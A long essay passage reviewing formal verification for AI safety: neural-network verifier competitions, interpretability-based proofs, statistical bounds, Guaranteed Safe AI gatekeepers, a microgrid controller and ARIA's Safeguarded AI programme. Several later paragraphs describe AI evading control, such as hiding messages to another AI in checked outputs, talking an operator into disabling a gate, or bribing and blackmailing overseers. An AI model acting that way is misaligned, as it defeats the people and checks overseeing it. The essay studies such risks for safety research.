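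The 94 per cent covers only questions that participants proposed and voted to count, so it is not a success rate for networks in general. Some proposers removed questions that were too easy, and others shrank or simplified their networks so that the tools could handle them. The two vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of images correctly.

VGG-16 was the largest network in the contest, but frontier language models are far larger, with up to hundreds of billions of parameters according to Dolcetti and colleagues. A model with 500 billion parameters would be about 3,600 times the size of VGG-16 and more than six million times the size of the larger vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to a language model's. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that exact solvers and bounding methods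 still apply only to small networks, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained for this purpose. The best labels 84 per cent of the small photographs in a standard test set correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove for 66 per cent that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. When the permitted change was four times as large, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57 and 35 per cent. Even for these networks, one in twenty verification queries was still unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

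### Whether the verifiers are right

A tool that reports a violation in the competition must supply the offending input, which the organisers then check. Tools can report a proof without supplying evidence, and the answer stands unless a competitor finds a counterexample. This is a risk because the tools have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN.

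Some errors could go unnoticed. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. ACT may handle transformers unusually well, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The contest results don't show which, because the people who set these questions had removed any for which they found a counterexample.

The remedy is a certificate that a small program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. Such certificates would also show how far to trust Vibecheck, the runner-up. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong.

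Another difficulty is that many tools model a network with exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. A proof may therefore not hold for the running network when an output is extremely close to the limit.

### From stable labels to safe behaviour

Most of these proofs are like the earlier stop-sign example, where small changes to one photograph do not alter its label. Specialists call this property local robustness. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, a network lacks this property, and changing a single pixel of a dashboard photograph makes it classify a red traffic light as green.

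Engineers prove robustness largely because they can state it without defining a traffic light in terms of pixels. For text generators, even robustness is difficult to state. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest requiring similar outputs for similar inputs, but then someone has to define when two answers are similar.

The competition comes closest to chatbot safety with two sentence filters. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs then classifies 30 of them. The designers generated rewordings and misspellings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The tools had to prove that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly, which was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

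Neither verdict applies directly to sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and an unanticipated rewording may fall outside the box. The language model that produces the numbers remains unverified. The designers propose using verified filters to screen inputs to a larger model, which is a realistic use, but the guarantee would cover only the filter.

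Verification tools are much further from proving that a model does not deceive. A proof would have to cover every conversation, and its specification would have to define which statements are false, which are true but misleading, and what the model internally represents about the subject. Whether an answer helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows and what other answers they can combine with it. No one can write either property as inequalities on a network's outputs, so even a verifier with unlimited speed could not prove them.

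### Proofs that use a network's internals

A verifier that works only from a network's parameters has to search through cases. Someone who understands how the network solves its task might write a much shorter proof. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to gain this understanding by working out which algorithm a trained network has learned.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to return the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 (about 17 million) possible lists, and running the network on all of them proves exactly how often it is right. The network works by giving the most weight to the largest number and copying that number to the output. A proof based on this mechanism needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and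 can then bound the network's error rate on the rest.

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and tended to guarantee less accuracy. The main obstacle was what they call structureless error. The learned parameters never match the simple mechanism exactly, and the differences look like noise. A proof must either examine these differences in detail, which makes it long, or assume that they all have the worst possible effect. These worst-case assumptions compound over the many steps of a computation, and the guarantee soon becomes worthless. This is a serious problem for scaling the method up, because larger models have many more steps.

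In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a different method to attention heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. Attention heads are the components that determine how much each word draws on the others. Earlier researchers had put two of these heads in the same category because both react to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tested whether each head would keep giving the most weight to the same word if the numbers that represent the words shifted slightly. They could certify this on all 60 sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other.

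For whole-model checks, the researchers permit shifts of only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, so the range around a text contains no other text. Each certificate therefore covers one sentence plus numerical disturbances that no user can type. The results for the model's deeper layers also rest partly on sampled estimates, which the researchers multiply by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 trials, but such testing is not proof. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 per cent of cases and took about 45 minutes for each.

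Some proofs depend on people understanding how a network works, and the largest teams working on this have changed their priorities. Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to break models down into components and explain how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. It has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to produce, but has had more success translating internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already uses such translations in its monitors, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

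Part of the reason is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models during the attacks. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar turn at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress.

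Two of the leading teams are no longer mainly pursuing the kind of understanding that compact proofs of large models would need, though their decisions do not prove that full explanation is impossible.

### Statistical substitutes for proof

Where a proof is out of reach, sampling can sometimes provide a weaker guarantee for a network of any size. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), an engineer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy, and takes the most common label. A slightly altered image produces almost the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label receives at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the label is safe from every change smaller than

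R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The engineer has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, such as 99.9 per cent, and not with certainty.

Smoothing was applied to large photographs early on. Cohen and colleagues certified that the label would stay correct under any change up to a distance of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image, a distance of 0.5 changes each value by only a third of one brightness level out of 255. The guarantee also applies to the vote over noisy copies of the image, so the original network alone may still be fragile. Like most of the proofs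 in the competition, it covers only the stability of a label.

For language models, researchers instead try to estimate how often something goes wrong. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Chatbots choose each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many answers. Sampling those answers gives an upper bound on the probability of a harmful one. By the rule that turns 3,000 samples with no harmful answers into a bound of one in a thousand, a bound of one in a million takes about three million such samples. At a rate of one in a million, a model that answers a billion questions a day could still give 1,000 harmful answers a day.

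Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a guaranteed, rather than merely probable, lower bound on how often a model gives harmful answers. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which every branch is a token with a known probability. Suppose the model begins an answer with a particular token with probability 0.01, follows it with a second one with probability 0.1, and a judge rules that these two tokens are already harmful. Then at least 0.01 × 0.1, or one answer in a thousand, is harmful. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful branches that a search finds gives a lower bound even if the search is incomplete. To find such branches quickly, the researchers push the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, but they compute the probabilities from the unaltered model.

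This method can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful answers, but not that the model is safe, because the unexplored branches may contain more harm. The judge is typically another neural network, so the bound applies to what the judge labels harmful, and only for a single prompt. Nazeri and colleagues note that Wu and Hilton, and Jones and colleagues, have estimated the rate of harmful answers over whole collections of prompts, but without a guarantee that the estimates are correct.

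## The plan to prove safety against a model of the world

Verification tools cannot handle large networks, so some researchers propose to leave the network unverified and check its outputs instead. Before a program the AI has written runs, or a command it has issued reaches a machine, the AI would have to supply a proof that the consequences are acceptable, and a small trusted program would check the proof. The network could then be any size, and nobody would need to understand it. But a proof about consequences requires a mathematical description of whatever the output affects, which may be a power grid, a human body or a society.

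### Proof as a condition for acting

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe the most ambitious version of this idea. Even an untrusted AI could supply the proofs, because they are easy to check. A proof checker for Metamath, a language that can express nearly all of mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

The proposal extends proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only programs with such proofs, and secure devices that allow a physical action only after checking that it complies with written rules. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, any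 one of four checks could stop the attack. The design software would release only designs proved safe, the data centre would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require proofs too.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most programs with such proofs will not be neural networks. A network would discover how to do a task, and another AI would rewrite that method as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add binary numbers and an automatic tool extracted its method as a Python program. A proof then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. But people already knew a short method for addition, and they know of none for recognising stop signs.

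Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of very capable AI. They reason from Gödel's completeness theorem that a computer with finitely many states has either a proof of safety or a flaw, which a capable adversary may find. This is correct, since a complete list of the computer's states and what follows each would count as a proof. But the list may be far too long to write down, and if NP and coNP differ, some safe networks have no short proof. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a flaw exists.

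### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bring this proposal and several related ones under one name. Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio belong to the team. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
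- The verifier supplies a certificate that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification if the world model is right.

Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a network's outputs to its inputs. It might prove that a command never exceeds 50 megawatts, but not that the command won't overheat a power line.

A gatekeeper applies the scheme to individual actions. The AI proposes an action, and the gatekeeper passes it on only if it comes with a valid certificate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) sets out a British research programme to build such a gatekeeper and names grid balancing as a possible demonstration. Pérez-Acle showed that no gatekeeper of this kind can admit every safe program, so any such gatekeeper will reject some harmless actions.

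Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
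| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logical rules with neural networks for some concepts | Automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI, every part audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
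| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures are likeliest |
| 8 | | | Sampling with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

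Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough when there is a formal proof, since people don't have to read the proof. But a strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model, because with a level 1 world model the verifier would prove facts about a simulator that nobody understands.

A world model can give a range instead of an exact prediction where the modellers are unsure. If electricity demand in the next minute may lie anywhere between 900 and 1,100 megawatts, the verifier has to show that the proposed action is safe for every value in that range. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but it makes the gatekeeper block more actions.

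### A controller for a power grid

Electricity generation and consumption must balance at every moment to keep a European grid's frequency at 50 hertz. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid operator, lists inaccurate weather forecasts and sudden changes at power plants among the causes of imbalance. Operators can't tell exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is available. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts Britain's balancing costs at over £3 billion a year. A learned controller could save money by running the grid closer to its limits, but only if it never crosses them.

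In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues worked through a smaller version of this problem. A microgrid connects a few local power sources, such as solar panels, batteries and diesel generators, and can run with or without the main grid. In their system, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the voltage, and a decision module can hand control to a simple traditional backup controller. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes it as widely adopted in control applications.

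The world model consists of equations for the inverters, the devices that connect sources such as solar panels to the grid. Under the backup controller, an inverter's voltage v changes at the rate

dv/dt = v⁰ − v + λ(Q* − Q)

Here v⁰ is the target voltage, λ is a controller setting, Q is the inverter's reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that mainly affects voltage), and Q* is the desired value of Q. Further equations give Q in terms of the neighbouring inverters and the properties of the lines. The equations do not include customers' demand explicitly, and the researchers represent changes in demand by varying the desired power.

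The specification requires the voltage to stay within set limits. To prove that the backup controller meets it, the researchers look for a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state and never falls from positive to negative while the backup is in control.

A simplified case with one inverter shows how this works. Let y be the voltage's deviation from its target in per cent, and suppose the limit is 10. If Q equals Q*, the equation reduces to dy/dt = −y. Take h = 100 − y², which is negative exactly when the voltage is outside the limits. Under the backup controller, h changes at the rate −2y × (−y) = 2y², which is never negative, so a voltage that starts within the limits stays there.

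The decision module uses h to check the neural network's actions. Suppose y = 8, so h = 36, and the network's next action would raise the voltage by one point. The module estimates that h would fall by 2 × 8 × 1 = 16, to 20. This estimate is off by at most 1² = 1, so h would be at least 19, and the module allows the action. Raising the voltage by three points would reduce h by about 48, to below zero, so the module would switch to the backup. It also switches if the grid might leave the range of states for which the error bound holds.

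The module never examines the network's weights. It has to check only one step ahead because the backup can recover from any state in which h is positive. Damare and colleagues prove that the microgrid stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and follows this rule. In an industry-standard simulator, the voltage stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. One of their two methods for finding h trains a small ReLU network and then verifies it with a solver, which existing tools can easily do.

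The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the equations and the measurements, but the module can allow for small errors. If the voltage sensor is accurate only to within one point, the true voltage may be 9 when the sensor reads 8. Then h may be only 19, and raising the voltage by one point could reduce it to 0. The module would therefore block an action that it allowed before. The guarantee still holds, but the backup takes over more often.

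A larger discrepancy, such as a failed line, can make the equations wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with measurements and switches to a backup when they diverge. In the microgrid, however, the proof for the backup uses the same equations, so the line failure may invalidate that proof too. Their example of a self-driving car suggests proving a more modest property of the backup under weaker assumptions. Grid engineers might prove that the backup keeps the voltage within wider limits after any single line fails. They would have to do this in advance, since a grid cannot simply stop while someone corrects the model.

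*TwinGridShield* (2026) applies a similar gate to grid commands from language models. A simulation of the network calculates what each command would do, and the gate blocks any command that would break one of the encoded limits. The guarantee assumes that the simulation and the measurements are accurate. In tests with randomly generated commands, the results depended on the accuracy of the network model, the measurements and the equipment ratings. The paper leaves voltage limits to future work, so a command could pass this gate and still cause the voltage violations that Damare and colleagues' system prevents.

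### Whether a proof about symbols protects anyone

The most detailed critique of these plans is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). The team behind the original proposal answers it point by point in a reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's basic objection is that a proof is about symbols, not the world. Engineers proved that the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander would run correctly, but this did not prove that the lander would land safely, or even that its computer would not short-circuit. The reply is that every guarantee is indeed conditional on a model, but any approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets others inspect them.

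A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will stay safe in practice with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. To be 99 per cent sure of a safe day, engineers need a model that is wrong no more than about once in 8.6 million steps. They have to measure ε, because no proof can supply it. The requirement is easier to meet over shorter periods, and even a guarantee of a few seconds can be useful if there is a backup controller.

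A model's record of past errors may be misleading once an AI optimises against the model. Suppose the model overstates how much power one line can carry. A controller that minimises costs will send as much power through that line as the model permits, so it will run into the error far more often than human operators did. Engineers have long built reliable bridges with imperfect models, but they were not searching for weaknesses in those models. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent.

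*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more sweeping version of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a proof may become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This is a minor worry because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, present theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. A wrong equipment rating is much more likely to cause a failure than a discovery about quantum gravity.

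### Models and measurements that do not exist

Dickson next objects that the worst threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, for which nobody has adequate models. A leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure a body's initial state in enough detail to run the simulation.

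*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a useful model can leave out most details. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Initial conditions don't have to be exact either if the model accepts ranges, as the voltage example shows. However, the robot is weak evidence for guarantees, because a player can lose points and still win. The paper also notes that the spring model has no certified error bound.

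Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But such an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier must account for every action it allows. The AI's model may also be a neural network that people can't interpret, which wouldn't help anyone write a proof.

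Learned world models have improved mainly at prediction. Zou explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) that they can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but usually don't represent what would happen if visibility changed, or the conditions under which their predictions hold. A safety argument needs both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says they are still challenging to build.

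Both sides expect AI to make proofs easier to find. Dickson doubts that AI will help as much with models and specifications before it becomes dangerous itself. The reply proposes narrow AI assistants that draft parts of a model and look for surprising implications, while experts audit the result. This seems realistic for grids, where experts know what a correct model looks like, but less promising where no expert could recognise one.

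### What a DNA synthesiser could be proved not to do

A DNA synthesiser makes DNA with whatever sequence the user enters. Tegmark and Omohundro want it to start only if it is given a proof of safety, but Dickson doubts that such a proof is possible. Whether it is possible depends largely on what the specification says.

Engineers could specify that the machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the easier early applications, since the proof concerns only how the machine compares sequences and needs no model of biology. However, the list will not include new pathogens. Engineers could instead require a digital signature from an authority that has approved the sequence, and prove that the machine refuses unsigned orders. The authority would then have to decide which sequences are dangerous. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*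 defends a similar aim, which is to guarantee that every order has been screened.

Dickson objects to a stronger specification, that the machine cannot make anything dangerous, arguing that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the entire human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a shortcut. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so a verifier could compare every protein that the sequence encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, it would model only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane and check whether the virus could get in. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect people. Because the model is cautious, the rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

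The shortcut shows that simulating a whole body is not always necessary, but the rule is not cautious enough. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check that considers only proteins could miss them. Toxins can harm people without infecting them, and a crop disease could cause a famine without entering human cells. Each gap requires another rule, and no theorem establishes when the rules are complete. The reply concedes that even the basic check is currently too hard. For now, engineers can specify "cannot make these pathogens" or "cannot make anything without approval", but not "cannot make a dangerous pathogen".

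### Whether the machine matches the proof

A flawless proof about a synthesiser's design does not show that the actual machine was built to that design. Dickson mentions manufacturing defects, altered wiring and secret backdoors. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a hidden component on a chip charges up whenever a rare instruction runs and eventually gives the attacker access.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to surround a machine's critical parts with sensors that erase its cryptographic keys if they detect tampering. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to one particular machine. These measures would make an attack more expensive. But proving that the sensors detect every attack would require a model of every physically possible attack, which Tegmark and Omohundro list among the problems still to solve.

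The danger depends on who has the machine. A synthesiser's owner may be the attacker, with months to work on it undisturbed, while a grid operator can guard the control room. Erasing keys suits a synthesiser, because one that doesn't work is harmless. In a grid controller, it could let attackers cause the shutdown they want just by setting off the sensors.

### Which parts of a self-driving car can be proved safe

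A self-driving car is harder to prove safe than a microgrid because it shares the road with people. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* argues that engineers can still build a strong safety guarantee in layers.

| Layer | What engineers can establish | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the operating system | Proof that faults such as deadlocks cannot occur | Working hardware |
| Sensors | Measured failure rates, reduced by using several sensors | Tests that resemble real roads |
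| Driving rules | Proof that a car following them will not cause a crash | Correct sensor data and lawful behaviour by others |
| Neural network that drives | Proof that a simple gate blocks commands that break the rules | Correct data reaching the gate |

The driving rules come from a scheme called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A simplified rule for following another car shows what such a proof involves. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the car in front can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and the one behind reacts within a second and then brakes at at least 4 metres per second squared. The front car needs at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The rear car needs at most 20 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 70 metres. A gap of more than 45 metres therefore prevents a collision, however the driver in front brakes. If worn brakes slow the rear car by only 3 metres per second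 squared, the gap has to be about 62 metres. The proof for 45 metres is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this car because it assumes stronger braking.

The specification is also narrower than "no crashes". It requires only that the car not cause a crash, so a reckless driver can still hit it. This standard is sensible and similar to the one for human drivers, but passengers may expect more from a car described as provably safe.

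Perception is the weakest layer. A gate can stop the neural network from driving too close to a pedestrian only if it has correct information about the pedestrian's position, which usually comes from another neural network. As with stop signs, there is no specification to prove, so engineers have to estimate the error rate. Using several sensors helps if they fail independently. Two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would then both miss only one in a million, but the same fog may impair both. The overall guarantee combines proofs with measured failure rates, so it can be no better than the measurements.

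### From control systems to general assistants

For narrow control systems, Dickson's objections are mostly reasons to take precautions. Grid engineers have equations they can test against measurements every day, limits they can write as inequalities, and a backup that can take over within a second. They can add margins for error and guard the equipment. Unmodelled failures remain possible, but engineers accept that risk in every other safety-critical machine.

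A general assistant has none of these advantages. Its output is text that may reach anyone, and whether the text does harm depends on what its readers believe and do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on the choices of individual people. Dalrymple and colleagues give more ambitious examples, including a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to people, and an AI that stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems. They name the model and specification each would need, but nobody has written them.

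An AI that answers questions also has no equivalent of the backup controller that can bring a voltage back within its limits, because no backup can make a person forget what they have read. A monitor can't easily detect that an answer has misled someone, either.

A capable AI could also hide something harmful, such as a message to another AI, in an output that passes the check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the output is the only correct solution. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which leaves it almost no room to hide anything. This could work for a grid schedule if exactly one schedule has the lowest cost, but not for an essay or a piece of advice, where many answers are acceptable.

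The reply instead favours building many narrow systems, each with its own model and specification. A general assistant could use them too. *TwinGridShield*, for example, proposes a gate that checks an assistant's commands to a grid and leaves the rest of its behaviour alone. Such a guarantee covers only one channel, and the assistant may have others. It might, for instance, talk an operator into switching the gate off. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people in charge of dangerous equipment.

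## What projects that produce formal proofs have delivered

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research for the British government. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 as an attempt to build the gatekeeper described in the previous section. The programme now aims mainly to help AI write proofs about software, where other organisations have since produced striking results.

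### ARIA's first plan

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out three planned lines of work, each meant to answer a common objection. Some people doubt that anyone can specify safety in the real world, so the programme would build a tool that let experts on power grids or epidemics write models and specifications without being mathematicians. To answer the objection that a provably safe system could not compete, a team would train a controller that had a proven limit on its probability of failure and still outperformed controllers without one, at least in simulation. To answer the objection that nobody would use such a system, the programme would put one into service at a real organisation. ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine-learning work, all for a single non-profit organisation.

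The plan also aimed to make countries and companies racing to build powerful AI more willing to agree on a safer path. They may cut corners because they expect their rivals to do so. Dalrymple argued that they could rationally agree to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if this path took less than 15 years and offered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. He thought the prevailing estimates were 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped that a successful programme would shift them to 13 years and 6 per cent.

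### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably reject all the applicants, because general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary skills. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the track immediately.

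This was a sensible reason to save the money, but it is not evidence about whether the original goal was achievable. Better general models can help describe a power grid mathematically and search for proofs. Dalrymple's plan also involved turning a powerful model into a network that is easy to verify, and it is less clear that general progress will solve that problem. ARIA stopped before any team had tried, so the programme has not shown whether a provably safe controller can outperform an ordinary one on a complex system.

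ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says these projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The demonstration would have mattered most if developers had kept high-risk models off the open market, but ARIA now considers the hypothesis that they would do so disproved.

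Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the beginning, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. The reduced chance of consensus is a serious setback for the original theory, in which a successful demonstration was supposed to make an agreement possible, because even a working gatekeeper protects nobody from developers who choose not to use one.

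### What the programme has produced so far

The £18 million went to the programme's other technical work, an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in parallel while people audit the specifications. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. Ammann wants to move on to programs that run many tasks at once, then to chips, and eventually to physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices.

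Some of these systems would contain neural networks. Ammann expects that proving directly that a network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and proposes training a second network as a certificate, much as Damare and colleagues did for their microgrid. Such certificates apply to controllers with a precise model and a precise goal. The thesis offers no comparable method for a general assistant.

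ARIA's most detailed example of progress is a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses, and is now developing products with industrial partners. ARIA does not report a gatekeeper or a verified AI controller in regular use. For the cybersecurity work, it wants teams to build components in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks them. ARIA is inviting further proposals, but the current version of its *Safeguarded AI* does not yet name the winners of the first call.

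The programme has mostly done preparatory work so far, but it runs until the end of 2027 and may still deliver verified systems. The best evidence that proofs can protect real systems comes from outside the programme.

### Proofs about ordinary software

An operating system's kernel decides which programs may use which parts of the memory and which devices, so an attacker who controls the kernel controls the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the minimum and leaves everything else to separate programs. Its developers proved that the code behaves as its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

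The US military research agency DARPA tested this kind of software in a programme called HACMS, led by Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired experts on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This partly answers Dickson's worry that proofs are only about symbols. The proofs depended on a model of the hardware, but the model was good enough that these attackers could not get past the verified parts. Other attackers might have succeeded, and the rest of the helicopter's software had no such proof.

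Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years. Few organisations could afford to verify their software at that rate, and most programs are far larger than seL4. Maintaining a proof also costs money, because any change to the code may invalidate it.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs reuse, for example to read a type of file.

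The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library. Engineers run them on millions of varied inputs to see whether anything crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about every input up to a set size. Claude then tried to prove each statement in Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs. Rocq's kernel, a small part of the program, checked whether each proof was valid.

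EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each proof covers one of the 239 test programs, compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V. The proof guarantees that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could establish this. Memory errors matter because attackers often use them to take control of a computer.

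The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the parts of a library that the test program uses.
- It does not require the output to be correct. A library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could pass.
- It assumes a model of the processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one task running at a time.
- It applies to the RISC-V version. Most computers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions.
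- In some cases Claude first repaired the code, so the proof does not cover copies without the repair.

Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe. The work took a few weeks, which is not comparable to seL4's 20 person-years because "never crashes" is a much weaker property than "does everything its specification requires". The property is also the same for every program, so the researchers did not have to write a separate specification for each library.

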